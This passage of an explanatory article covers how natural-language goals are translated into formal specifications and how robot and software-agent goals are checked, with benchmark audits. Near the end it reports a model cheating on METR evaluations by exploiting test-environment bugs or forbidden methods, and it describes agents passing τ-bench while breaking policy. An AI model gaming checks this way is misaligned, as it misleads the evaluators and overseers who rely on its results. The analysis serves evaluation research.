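| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 85 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84 | 3 | 3 |

The best model translated only three more goals correctly than the worst, and each model answered each goal once, so the ranking could easily change in another test. The kinds of error are more informative than the ranking. Most mistakes were about whether a goal could be expressed as a formula, and the models rarely wrote a wrong formula for a goal that could be.

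The test was easier than the number of goals suggests, because some goals are so alike that a model that can translate one can probably translate the others. The four parking goals all describe the same arrangement of the same twelve cars in slightly different words. The four cocktail goals are all sentences like "Shot 1 contains cocktail 2, shot 2 contains cocktail 3".

The researchers scored the inexpressible goals generously, counting any refusal as correct without checking the explanation. A tester who received a wrong explanation might change the wrong part of the request. The researchers scored expressible goals more carefully, having a PDDL expert review every answer that didn't match a reference exactly.

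The authors work for Filuta AI and have also published research on testing video games with planners. The company therefore has a commercial interest in showing that testers can use ordinary English, but this gives it no obvious reason to favor one model over another.

### Why a goal can be inexpressible

The testers' goals fail for several reasons, and the same problems can occur in a kitchen:

| Reason | A tester's goal | What is missing | A similar request at home |
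|---|---|---|---|
| No predicate | "hide under a staircase" | The domain file has no atom for hiding or for being under something | Put the cups away quietly |
| No clock | "destroy enemy's base within 30 minutes" | The model has no measure of time | Finish in ten minutes |
| A comparison of two runs | "test that building a soldier on higher tech level is faster" | A goal describes the result of one plan, not the difference between two | Check that a bigger tray saves time |
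| An ambiguous word | "build an army of 5 tanks" | The game has more than one kind of tank | Put the good cups away |
| A claim that something is impossible | "Verify you can't shoot when there is no ammo" | One final state can't show that every attempt would fail | Make sure the toddler can't open the cupboard |
| A probability | "A rifleman shooting at other rifleman should win the shootout in 50% times" | The model treats every action's result as certain | Break no more than one cup in a hundred |

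An engineer can add a missing predicate and the actions that change it, or move to a version of PDDL that includes time. To compare two runs, somebody has to give the planner two goals and compare the results. Only the person who made the request can settle what an ambiguous word means.

Whether a goal can be expressed often depends more on the domain file than on the English wording. The testers' goals include "Eliminate a bot with a shotgun" for one game and "build a pulse tank and use it to destroy an enemy light quad" for another. Both specify a weapon, but only the second goal can be expressed, presumably because only the second game's model records what destroyed the target.

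Claims that something is possible are also easier to express than claims that something is impossible, which no single plan can prove. Balyo and colleagues count "Test that it's possible to build air fighter unit" as expressible because a plan that builds one proves the claim.

When a model writes a formula for an inexpressible goal, it usually has to leave something out. In the enemy base example, the formula might require destroying the base but omit the 30-minute condition. The planner would then find a plan, and the tester could wrongly believe that the full goal had been tested.

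### Everyday speech

None of these studies measures how often a model would understand everyday speech, such as a parent talking in a kitchen. Planetarium uses descriptions generated from templates. Rosa and colleagues generated the English for one set of problems directly from the reference files, and they acknowledge that even their hand-written descriptions are more formal than open-ended speech. Schön and colleagues used mine commands paraphrased by a language model, and they note that instructions written by people are scarce. The game testers' goals are the closest to ordinary language, but the testers knew they were writing instructions for a test.

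People at home leave out much of what these texts include. A parent doesn't list every cup and its location before asking a robot to tidy up, and may change the request halfway through a sentence. The benchmarks also usually have only one reference for each text. The parent's command about the cups and the nursery has eight readings, so a benchmark that chose one would count the other seven as errors, even if the parent meant one of them.

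An overall accuracy rate also gives every mistake the same weight. Leaving out cup 2 and leaving out the nursery rule each count as one wrong translation, although the parent would care much more about the nursery rule. Even a high rate allows frequent mistakes if people use the robot often. If each translation has a 97 per cent chance of being right and the errors are independent, a household that gives ten commands a day will have at least one wrong translation on about 26 per cent of days.

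## Checking a translated goal before the agent acts

If a robot receives a wrong translation on one day in four, something has to catch the mistake before the robot moves. Six checks can help. It makes sense to run the cheap automatic ones first and to disturb the parent last:

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Do the syntax and types fit the domain file? | A missing bracket, an unknown predicate, `(in cupboard cup1)` | Any well-formed formula with the wrong meaning |
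| 2. Can the agent reach the goal? | A cup that has to be in two places at once | A goal that is too weak |
| 3. Is the goal already true, or impossible to break? | "Eventually" in place of "always" | A goal that requires some work, but the wrong work |
| 4. Do several translations agree? | An occasional slip | A mistake that most of the translations share |
| 5. Does the formula match the command when translated back into English? | A reversed "if … then", a missing duty | An ambiguity that the new English sentence repeats |
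| 6. Does the user confirm it? | A reading the user didn't intend | Anything nobody thinks to ask about |

### Checks on the formula alone

The first three checks need only the formula, the domain model and the starting state. A parser finds unbalanced brackets, but a bracket in the wrong place can still give a well-formed formula. Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, report that GPT-4o made this mistake with "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there":

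- GPT-4o's formula: `F(monument_3 ∧ photo) ∧ G monument_3`
- Correct formula: `F(monument_3 ∧ photo ∧ G monument_3)`

GPT-4o's version requires the robot to be at the monument from the first step. The second check catches this mistake if the robot starts anywhere else, because no plan exists, but the formula passes if the robot starts at the monument.

If no plan can achieve the goal, the translation may still be correct, because the two duties in the parent's command conflict on some readings. The software should first look for a translation error and, if it finds none, tell the parent about the conflict.

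For a final-state goal, the third check is to evaluate the formula in the starting state. If it is already true, either the job is done or the goal is too weak. A prohibition needs a different test, because a robot that does nothing will normally obey it. The software can look for something the robot could do that would break the rule. Suppose the translator writes `F(asleep → ¬nursery)` instead of `G(asleep → ¬nursery)`. The robot starts in the kitchen, so the first formula is true at once and nothing the robot does later can make it false. The robot can break the correct rule, for example by entering the nursery during a nap.

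The software should test each part of a formula separately. `F tidy ∧ F(asleep → ¬nursery)` is false until the robot puts the cups away, so testing the whole formula would not reveal that its second half is useless.

### Voting among equivalent formulas

A language model can translate the same sentence differently each time, and comparing several translations may expose an error. *SELP* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses equivalence voting. The model translates the command several times, a program groups the formulas that have the same meaning, and the goal comes from the largest group.

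Suppose ten translations of the nursery rule fall into three groups:

| Translations | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | `G(asleep → ¬nursery)` | Stay out during every nap |
| 3 | `G(asleep → G ¬nursery)` | Once a nap has begun, never enter again |
| 1 | `G(¬nursery → asleep)` | Whenever the robot is out of the nursery, the baby is asleep |

The six formulas in the first group can be written differently, for example as `¬F(asleep ∧ nursery)` or `G(¬asleep ∨ ¬nursery)`, which are true of the same traces. To compare two formulas, the program searches for a trace that satisfies one but not the other, and groups them together if none exists. A trace in which the robot enters the nursery just after a nap satisfies the first formula in the table but not the second, so these two belong in separate groups. The program then chooses the group of six.

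Wu and colleagues argue that a model with over 50 per cent accuracy can give high confidence through majority voting. If each translation has an 80 per cent chance of being right and the errors are independent, at least six out of ten will be right about 97 per cent of the time. But translations of one sentence by one model are rarely independent. A model that translates four fifths of commands correctly every time, and makes the same mistake every time on each of the rest, also has an average accuracy of 80 per cent, but voting doesn't improve it.

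SELP then converts the winning formula into an automaton that blocks any continuation of the plan that would violate the formula. If the wrong formula wins the vote, the automaton will enforce it just as strictly. Compared with earlier planners, SELP improved the share of tasks completed in line with the command by 10.8 per cent for drone navigation and 20.4 per cent for robot manipulation. The drone plans were also 19.8 per cent more efficient. These gains come from voting, the automaton and extra training of the planning model together, so they don't show how much voting contributed.

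### When most translations share a mistake

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which selecting the most common formula produces the wrong one. The task is to specify a program that returns the position of the last number in a list that is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such number. Out of 30 translations by Qwen3.6-Flash, five were correct. Eight shared a formula that allowed −1 for any list, so a program that always returned −1 would have satisfied it. The remaining translations were split among other formulas, so the formula shared by eight was selected.

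Dai and colleagues define two properties that a correct formula needs. Write ⟦ψ⟧ for the outcomes that formula ψ permits and ⟦η⟧ for those the person intends:

- ψ is sound if ⟦ψ⟧ ⊆ ⟦η⟧, meaning that it permits only intended outcomes.
- ψ is complete if ⟦η⟧ ⊆ ⟦ψ⟧, meaning that it permits every intended outcome.

A goal that is too weak is unsound, and one that is too strong is incomplete. The winning formula in the example was complete but unsound. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) mentions other mistakes that several translations could share, such as covering only the common cases or leaving out part of the sentence.

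Dai and colleagues have the model write the specification in two artificial languages so that the versions are less likely to share mistakes. A program cuts the model's first attempts into fragments and builds two vocabularies from them, chosen so that the same formula has a different structure in each. The model then writes the specification again in both languages, and the system accepts it only if a solver proves two of the results equivalent.

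The researchers compared this method with voting on two sets of programming tasks. On the easier set, HumanEval+, the first attempts included a correct specification for 39 per cent of tasks, but voting accepted a specification for 73 per cent, so it must have accepted a wrong one for at least a third of the tasks. The two-language method accepted a specification for 30 per cent. On the harder set, about half the specifications it accepted from GPT-5.4 mini were correct, compared with just over a quarter for voting. The method is more cautious than voting, but two equivalent results can still both be wrong. The researchers judged correctness by running tests, which could have missed some errors.

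### Translating the formula back into English

Another check is to have a language model describe the formula in English and compare the description with the original command. The prompts in *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) divide this work between two roles. The first must describe exactly what the formula states, without guessing what the user meant, because a guess might turn a faulty formula back into a sensible sentence and hide the fault. The second compares the description with the command on four points: the objects, their spatial relations, the timing and logic, and the use of "not", "all" and "some". Each point scores 1, 0.5 or 0, and the system averages the four scores.

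A literal description of `G(¬nursery → asleep)` is "At all times, if the robot is not in the nursery, the baby is asleep." Most parents would see that this is not what they asked for. The average score is less reliable. If the judge gives 0 for timing and logic and 1 for the rest, the formula scores 0.75, although it would send the robot into the nursery whenever the baby is awake. For a prohibition, one serious mismatch should be enough to reject the translation.

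The description also has to spell out what each atom stands for. If it expresses `F tidy` as "The cups will be in the cupboard", the parent will agree whichever cups `tidy` refers to. If it says "Cup 1 and cup 2 will be in the cupboard", the parent can see that cup 3 is missing from the goal.

A model can also make the same mistake when translating in both directions. Dai and colleagues tested a fully automatic version of this check, which translates a specification into English and back and accepts it if the result is equivalent to the original. On HumanEval+ it accepted a specification for 65 per cent of tasks, again well above the 39 per cent for which a correct one was available. A model used as the judge can also make errors, and the critic that Rosa and colleagues tested agreed with people in only 13 of 24 cases.

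### Deriving the plan and the specification separately

Zuzuárregui and Carpin (2026), in *As You Wish*, compare a plan with a formula instead of comparing formulas with each other. Their system at the University of California, Merced, plans work for farm robots from a farmer's written instructions:

1. Claude Sonnet 4 writes a plan. A separate agent running the same model writes an LTL formula from the same text. Neither sees the other's work, and the system checks only that they count the same number of tasks.
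2. A program called Spot generates example traces that satisfy the formula.
3. GPT-5, which comes from a different company, judges whether these traces fit the farmer's text. If it rejects them, the formula's author tries again.
4. SPIN, a program that searches every possible run of a system, checks whether the plan can violate the formula. If it can, the plan's author tries again.

The researchers tested 14 missions five times each:

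| Missions | Successful attempts | Conflicts found | Conflicts resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit wording, such as "less than 30°C" | 24 of 25 | 6 | 5 |
| Vaguer wording, such as "low" | 19 of 25 | 10 | 5 |
| Written by farmers | 20 of 20 | 0 | 0 |

Zuzuárregui and Carpin chose the farmers' missions from about 50 that they had collected, keeping those that the robot was able to perform.

The comparison works well when only one of the two authors makes a mistake. It can miss a constraint that both leave out or a mistake that both make, and shared mistakes are more likely because both authors are the same model reading the same text. One farmer asked for a 300-foot row of seeds in a field that measured about 285 by 275 feet. The models had these dimensions, but the system still produced a plan that would have taken the robot out of the field. This seems to be one of the missions the researchers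 counted as successful in all five attempts.

The judge sees only a few traces, so a formula that is too weak may pass because none of those traces is bad. When the text is ambiguous, the judge may also choose an interpretation without the farmer knowing. One mission asked for "2 CO2 readings of two trees next to each other", which could mean two readings of each tree, one of each, or two readings taken between them. GPT-5 rejected the first interpretation, and the formula's author wrote another. This counts as a successful correction, but only the person who wrote the instruction knows which interpretation was right. The system can show the traces to a person instead of to GPT-5.

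The nursery rule would be hard to enter because the system's restricted form of LTL has no "always" operator. The closest formula is `(¬asleep ∨ ¬nursery) U tidy`, which keeps the agent out of the nursery while the baby is asleep, but only until the cups are away.

### How ConformalNL2LTL decides when to ask

A robot that never asks about its commands will act on its mistakes, but asking about every command is tiresome. Sundarsingh and colleagues built ConformalNL2LTL, which uses commands with known translations to set how uncertain a new translation must be before the system asks about it. This technique, called conformal prediction, lets the user choose a target success rate.

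The system builds a formula one piece at a time, where each piece is an operator or an atom. At every step it asks a language model for the next piece ten times and treats the frequency of each answer as a rough measure of confidence. Calibration works as follows:

1. The researchers take D commands with their correct formulas. In the experiments, D was 200.
2. For each command, two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3, go through the correct formula piece by piece. The system records how often each model proposes the correct piece.
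3. It keeps the lowest of these frequencies, F, and gives the command a score of r = 1 − F. A high score means that at least one model had trouble with at least one piece.
4. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For a target success rate of 1 − α, the cut-off q is the score at position ⌈(D + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 200 commands and a target of 95 per cent, 201 × 0.95 = 190.95, so q is the 191st score.

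For a new command, a piece remains a candidate if its frequency is at least 1 − q. Suppose q is 0.7, so the threshold is 0.3, and the system has written `G(asleep →`. GPT-4o outputs `¬` six times and `G` four times. `¬` leads to "stay out during naps" and `G` leads to "never enter again". Both are above the threshold, so the system queries DeepSeek. If DeepSeek outputs `¬` nine times and `G` once, only `¬` passes for both models, and the system continues without asking the user. If DeepSeek is evenly split, the user has to choose. If none of the candidates is right, the user can stop the translation, which counts as a failure.

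The finished formula will mean the same as the command with a probability of at least 1 − α if new commands come from the same distribution as the calibration commands and the user chooses the right answer whenever the system offers it. This guarantee is an average over all commands, so a system could meet a 95 per cent target even if most of its failures were on prohibitions like the nursery rule.

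Sundarsingh and colleagues calibrated the system on delivery and transport commands. They then tested it on commands of the same kind and on unfamiliar ones about sending messages, interacting with people and exploring:

| Target | Success, familiar commands | Commands with a question to the user | Success, unfamiliar commands | Commands with a question to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 79.5% | 3.5% |
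| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 80.5% | 4% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 84.5% | 6% |

On familiar commands, the system came close to each target or exceeded it, and asked the user very few questions. Without DeepSeek, it would have had to ask the user questions on 30 to 37 per cent of commands. In a related test, simply taking GPT-4o's most frequent answer at each step gave a success rate of 87.4 per cent.

Calibrating a robot in one setting and using it in another is risky. With a target of 95 per cent, about a fifth of the translations of unfamiliar commands were wrong, but the system asked about only 3.5 per cent of those commands. The models were often confident in wrong translations, and nothing about the threshold showed that it no longer applied.

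A change of user can have the same effect. One command in the data combined "until" and "while" so that it could be translated into two formulas with different meanings, and the researchers chose one as correct. They acknowledge that the system may perform worse if its user interprets such sentences differently from the person who calibrated it. The calibration examples for the parent's "while the baby sleeps" should therefore come from the household.

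### Asking about a situation

In ConformalNL2LTL, the user chooses between pieces of a formula, and few parents could choose between `¬` and `G`. Showing them the whole formula would hardly help. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2024) relies on a person to approve each formula, but that person must know the notation. It cites research showing that experts find it easier to check a formula than to write one, which is a good reason to give an engineer a draft but doesn't apply to someone who can't read it. *STL* (2023) observes that researchers often call such formulas interpretable when they have done no more than construct them.

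A better question describes a situation in which two readings give different verdicts. Software can find one by searching for a trace that satisfies one formula but not the other, the same search that voting uses to separate groups. Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Requirements Formalization*, use simple traces of this kind to check translated requirements. In the vote on the nursery rule, the two largest groups disagreed about entering after a nap, so the question could be:

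"The baby has had a nap and is now awake. May the robot go into the nursery?"

"Yes" selects `G(asleep → ¬nursery)`, and "no" selects `G(asleep → G ¬nursery)`. The question "The baby is asleep. May the robot go into the nursery?" can't distinguish the two formulas, because both forbid the robot from entering while the baby is asleep.

Three yes-or-no questions can separate the eight readings of the full command:

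| Situation | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| The baby is asleep, and there is a cup on the hall floor. | Should the robot put it away? | "The cups" are all those in the house | "The cups" are those on the kitchen table |
| The baby is awake, and there are cups on the kitchen table. | Should the robot put them away now? | "While the baby sleeps" limits only keeping out | It limits both duties |
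| The baby is asleep. The robot has put the cups away, and somebody puts one back on the kitchen table. | Should the robot put it away again? | The duty continues | The job was finished |

Each situation has to test only one point. If the first question were about a cup in the nursery with the baby awake, "no" could mean that the cup isn't part of the job or that the robot should work only during naps. The question about the hall cup avoids this because it is set during a nap, when both readings of "while" allow the robot to work.

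The robot rarely needs all three answers at once. If every cup in the house is on the kitchen table, the first question can wait. The software can compare the plans for each reading and ask only when the plans differ. Kiro's *Requirements analysis* describes a similar approach for software requirements, in which the user answers two-option questions and doesn't see the logic.

Disagreement between translations can also reveal a case that the user never considered. In one task that Dai and colleagues studied, a program had to decide whether a word or any rotation of its letters occurs inside another word. The description didn't mention an empty word. In one artificial language, eight out of ten specifications required the answer "false" for an empty word, and in the other, all ten required "true". The specifications within each language largely agreed, but comparing the two languages showed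 the need to ask the user what the program should answer for an empty word.

If the parent doesn't answer, the robot can follow the stricter reading of a prohibition. A robot that never enters the nursery after a nap has begun also stays out during every nap, so it satisfies both readings, though it has to leave the nursery cup where it is. *Safe Autoformalization* (2026) develops this idea by ordering candidate formulas by which ones imply which others. A solver finds these implications, and a separate judge decides whether a weaker formula still guarantees what the sentence requires. Only a wrong approval can permit a violation, since a wrong refusal just leaves the formula stricter than necessary.

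The parent's answers are worth keeping because they can serve as tests when the wording or the translator changes. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) studies a related method, in which a language model writes test cases from the English requirements and engineers use them to check the formula. Two cases would catch several of the faulty translations of the nursery rule: entering during a nap must break the rule, and entering after the baby wakes must not.

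Questions made by comparing formulas can cover only the points on which the formulas differ. None of the eight readings mentions noise, so the software would never generate a question about it.

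## Goals for software agents: instructions, tests and end-state checks

People who use agents to write code or operate software type an instruction, such as "fix the crash when the password is empty", and rarely state the goal as a formula. A language-model agent then reads files, edits them and runs commands until it reports that the job is finished. Often a separate program then checks the result, perhaps by running the repaired code on examples or by comparing the final database with the expected one.

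Such a program is a goal predicate, because it returns true or false for the state the agent leaves behind. The job therefore has two goal statements, the instruction and the check, which may not match. Like any goal formula, the check can be too weak or too strong.

### From tests to full specifications

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, uses that name for the automatic translation of informal wishes into specifications that software can check. He describes four levels:

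| Level | What it pins down | How software uses it | A result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | The right output for particular inputs | It runs the program on those inputs | Developers judged AI-written code about twice as accurately |
| Code contracts | Conditions before and after every run | It evaluates the conditions each time the program runs | Conditions written by language models caught one in eight real bugs in a collection from large Java projects |
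| Logical contracts | Conditions for every possible input | A verifier proves that the code meets them | Researchers verified nearly all the functions in 11 modules of data structures |
| Domain-specific languages | The complete behaviour of one kind of program | It generates the code from the specification | Researchers produced verified code for reading 20 network data formats |

Lahiri took part in the research behind all four results, and most of that research concerns self-contained benchmark problems. He lists side effects and changes to existing code among the unsolved problems, and both are common in everyday software work.

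A specification can also be wrong, even if experts have approved it. In one case, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. Every element of the result had to be in both lists, and no element could appear twice. Expert reviewers labelled this specification "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

To find such gaps before anyone writes the program, Lahiri proposes altering a correct answer in several ways and counting how many of the altered answers the specification rejects. For the lists [1,2,3] and [2,3,4], the correct answer is [2,3]. The specification rejects two of three altered answers, [2,2] because it repeats an element and [2,3,5] because 5 isn't in both lists, but it accepts the third, an empty list. Requiring an element to be in the result if and only if it is in both lists would make the specification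 reject the empty list too.

Lahiri calls a specification "complete" if it rejects wrong answers and "sound" if it accepts right ones. Dai and colleagues swap the two definitions, so readers need to check which one a report on specifications uses.

### Removing duplicate bookings

Suppose a small hotel has these bookings:

| Booking | Guest | Room | Date | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Ana | 4 | 3 May | yes |
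| 102 | Ben | 2 | 3 May | yes |
| 103 | Ana | 4 | 3 May | no |
| 104 | Ana | 5 | 3 May | yes |

Ana pressed the button twice for room 4, which produced bookings 101 and 103. She also booked room 5 for her parents. The owner tells an agent, "Remove duplicate bookings", and wants it to delete only 103.

The instruction is ambiguous in the way Lahiri illustrates with the list [1,2,3,2,4]. Removing duplicates can mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1,2,3,4], or dropping every number that appears more than once, which gives [1,3,4].

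A test settles this for one example:

```
before = [("Cara", 1, "3 May"), ("Cara", 1, "3 May"),
          ("Dev", 6, "3 May")]
assert remove_duplicates(before) == [("Cara", 1, "3 May"),
                                     ("Dev", 6, "3 May")]
```

A contract applies to any list of bookings. Here `key(b)` stands for a booking's guest, room and date:

```
# before the program runs
assert all(b.guest and b.room and b.date for b in before)
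# after it has run
assert all(b in before for b in after)
assert len({key(b) for b in after}) == len(after)
assert {key(b) for b in after} == {key(b) for b in before}
```

The condition before the run requires every booking to have a guest, a room and a date, because two bookings with blank names could look like duplicates. The three conditions after the run require that the program has not added or changed any bookings, that no two remaining bookings share a guest, room and date, and that every combination from the original list is still there.

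The last condition is easy to forget. Each of the hotel's four bookings can be kept or removed, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible results. The contract allows only two of them, one that keeps booking 101 and one that keeps 103, but without the last condition it would allow 12, including an empty table.

The owner can instead specify the final state of the database, in which the bookings table contains 101, 102 and 104, all unchanged. This allows exactly one of the 16 results, but it describes only this table on this day, whereas the owner can reuse the test and the contract tomorrow.

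Each version still allows something the owner would not accept:

| Version | A wrong outcome it allows | What would exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The agent deletes both 101 and 103, and Ana loses room 4 | "Keep one booking of each" |
| Test | The program always deletes the second booking in the list, which in the hotel's table is Ben's | More tests, with the duplicates in other positions |
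| Contract | The agent keeps the unpaid booking and deletes the paid one | A condition that a paid copy stays if there is one |
| Final database state | The agent emails Ana that the hotel has cancelled her stay, then leaves the right three bookings | A comparison of sent messages as well as bookings |

### Benchmarks that compare databases

Checks on the final state suit customer service, where most requests end in a change to some record. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, tested agents in this way for a shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has tools for reading and changing the company's records. One of the shop tasks looks like this:

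| Part of the task | Content |
|---|---|
| The customer's instructions, which the agent can't see | Mei Davis, postcode 80217, wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. She mentions both wishes together. If she can have only one, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. She is in debt, sad and very brief. |
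| The record | Order #W2890441 includes a blue one-litre steel water bottle that cost $54.04 |
| The shop's policy | A customer can return or exchange items from a delivered order only once, and must confirm first |
| The required change | The agent returns only the water bottle from this order, and the refund goes to Mei's credit card |
| Required text in the agent's replies | 54.04 and 41.64 |

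The score is the product of two numbers, each 0 or 1:

r = r_action × r_output

The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the one the required change produces, and the second is 1 if the replies contain the required text. The agent can look up any number of records, since reading them doesn't change the database.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can get full marks without doing the job properly. If it returns the bottle before Mei has confirmed, it breaks the shop's policy but leaves the database in the right state, just as the robot could cross the nursery at nap time and still finish in the kitchen. The search for two numbers is also weak, because an agent would still pass if it swapped them and told Mei she would save $41.64 by returning the bottle and $54.04 by exchanging the other items.

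Exact comparison also requires each task to have only one correct final database. If Mei's instructions didn't specify how she wanted her refund, the simulated customer might choose differently each time. The researchers therefore ran each shop task more than 40 times with an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo and looked for ambiguity in every task with a low success rate. Real customers often accept several outcomes, so anyone who writes goals this way has to choose one or list them all.

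Repeated trials also show how consistent an agent is. If it succeeds in c of n trials of a task, the estimated chance that k trials all succeed is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. An agent that succeeds in six of eight trials has a pass^1 of 75 per cent, but its pass^4 is 15/70, or about 21 per cent. In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61 per cent of the shop tasks in single trials, and its pass^8 was about 25 per cent.

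In March 2026, Sierra, the company that developed τ-bench, released the current version, τ³-bench, which adds spoken conversations and a simulated bank. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes the bank's 97 tasks, in which the agent has to find the rules and some of its tools in a collection of 698 documents. Each task has a target database state. *Learning on the Job* (2026) notes that in all but one of the tasks, a program can determine success without a language model as judge.

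In one of these tasks, the target state is the opposite of what the customer first requests. Yuki Nakamura asks to close her credit card because of the annual fee. The bank's rules require the agent to settle her $75 balance, record her reason for leaving and, because she has been a customer for three years, offer to waive the fee for a year. She accepts, so the agent passes only if it leaves the card open and waives the fee.

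Another task tests whether the agent can put actions in a workable order. Jordan Chen wants to close two accounts and open two others, and lists a closure first. But the bank won't open a business account for anyone with a closed account. He also needs an account at least 14 days old to open the savings account, and closing his current account too early would leave him with only a 12-day-old one. The agent can make all four changes only if it works out another order and explains it to him.

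When the bank tasks were released, the best agent completed 25.5 per cent of them in single trials. Giving the agents the necessary documents raised the best score to just 39.7 per cent, so finding the rules was only part of the difficulty. Barres, a co-author of the benchmark, reported a best score of 37.4 per cent in May 2026, and newer models may do better.

The goal-states in these benchmarks can be wrong too. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* announcement lists corrections to the older tasks, some of which had specified the wrong actions. *J-tau* (2026), which adapts the benchmark for Japanese, reports that τ-bench still contains tasks that are impossible or have more than one right answer.

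Comparing whole databases catches unwanted changes to any record in them. A check that covers only the requested change needs a separate test for side effects. AppWorld, a benchmark of 750 tasks in nine simulated apps, tests for both requested changes and side effects, according to a comparison in *When Interfaces Speak* (2026).

### When the tests don't match the instruction

Coding benchmarks usually rely on tests. Each problem in SWE-bench comes from a public Python project in which somebody reported a fault or asked for a change. The agent receives the report and the code from before the repair. Hidden tests check whether the agent has fixed the fault and whether the rest of the code still works. The project's programmers wrote these tests for their own repair, so the tests can depend on decisions that are not in the report.

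SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 such problems that software engineers screened in 2024 to remove unfair ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of them. OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent, or 82 problems:

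| Fault | Share of the 138 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require one particular way of writing the solution | 35.5% | The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the report |
| The tests check things the report didn't ask for | 18.8% | The tests cover three faults in a function, but the report describes only one |
| Other faults | 5.1% | |

Models often failed the problems in this sample, so its share of faulty problems is probably higher than the full set's. The 82 faulty problems are about 16 per cent of all 500 problems, but the audit didn't cover 362 of them.

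In both examples, the check is stricter than the instruction. The hotel owner would make the first mistake by rejecting a working program because its main function had a different name from the one in the test, and the second by rejecting it for not sorting the bookings by date, which nobody had asked for.

An agent can pass such a test by recalling the answer. In one problem, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the report didn't specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. All the frontier models OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original repairs or details of the problems, so a pass may reflect memory as well as skill. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark, and Epoch AI, a separate research organisation, labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

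OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. Investigating agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken. Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. Neither review covered the tasks that the filter had passed.

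Some of these tests were too weak. The engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents for 4.1 per cent. An agent can pass such a task by repairing only half the fault. A high score doesn't show that the tests are fair. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3 per cent. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, the sound tasks account for only 70 per cent, so the model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

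More people reviewed these benchmarks than will review most everyday checks. A developer who asks an agent to write both the code and the tests may have the opposite problem, because the agent can base both on the same misunderstanding of the request.

### Passing by forbidden means

A test can correctly identify a good result without showing how the agent obtained it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had this difficulty in June 2026 while measuring the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

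The model tried to cheat more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same kind of agent. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. The estimated time horizon depends on how these attempts count:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
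| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same evaluation. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate, so it doesn't solve the problem. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

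The important difference for someone writing a goal is that the first and last rows differ on whether the goal includes the rules on permitted methods. A person reading the tasks would say that it does, but a program that only inspects the final answer can't enforce those rules. METR believes that the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so stating the rules clearly may help. Relying on wording alone would still be unwise when the agent can access the program that judges it.

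### Agents that ask before they start

An agent can settle some ambiguities by asking the developer questions before writing any code. In *OSFOUNDRY*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system for work on operating systems in which one agent questions the developer repeatedly and studies the existing code. It then writes a plan that states the goals, non-goals, which parts of the code may change, and success criteria that people can observe or software can check. It also writes a specification of the behaviour the new code must preserve. Other agents write and review the code. If the review reveals a gap in the plan or specification, an agent revises it and the work continues.

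On 11 repairs to Linux, OSFoundry was 1.8 times as accurate as OpenAI's coding agent Codex running GPT-5.5. OSFoundry also has a separate reviewer and a store of knowledge about operating systems, so this result doesn't show how much the questions contributed.

*Ambig-SWE* (2025) uses a design that can separate the effect. It gives agents the 500 problems from SWE-bench Verified in three ways:

- Full: the agent gets the complete report.
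- Hidden: the agent gets a summary that omits details, and can't ask about them.
- Interaction: the agent gets the summary but can question a simulated user who has the complete report.

The difference between the full and hidden scores measures how much removing details lowers the score, and the difference between the interaction and hidden scores measures how much of that loss the agent recovers by asking questions. In an invented example, if an agent solved 60 per cent of problems with the full report, 30 per cent with the summary and 45 per cent with questions, asking would have recovered half the loss. The simulated user also knows which files need changes, so some of the gain could come from help finding the right code. A user who has only the report and the file locations may be unable to supply a name like `get_annotation`, which exists only in the tests.

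*Ambig-SWE* also found that the models it tested asked no questions unless the prompt explicitly told them to. This may not hold for newer agents, but a line inviting questions takes almost no effort to add.

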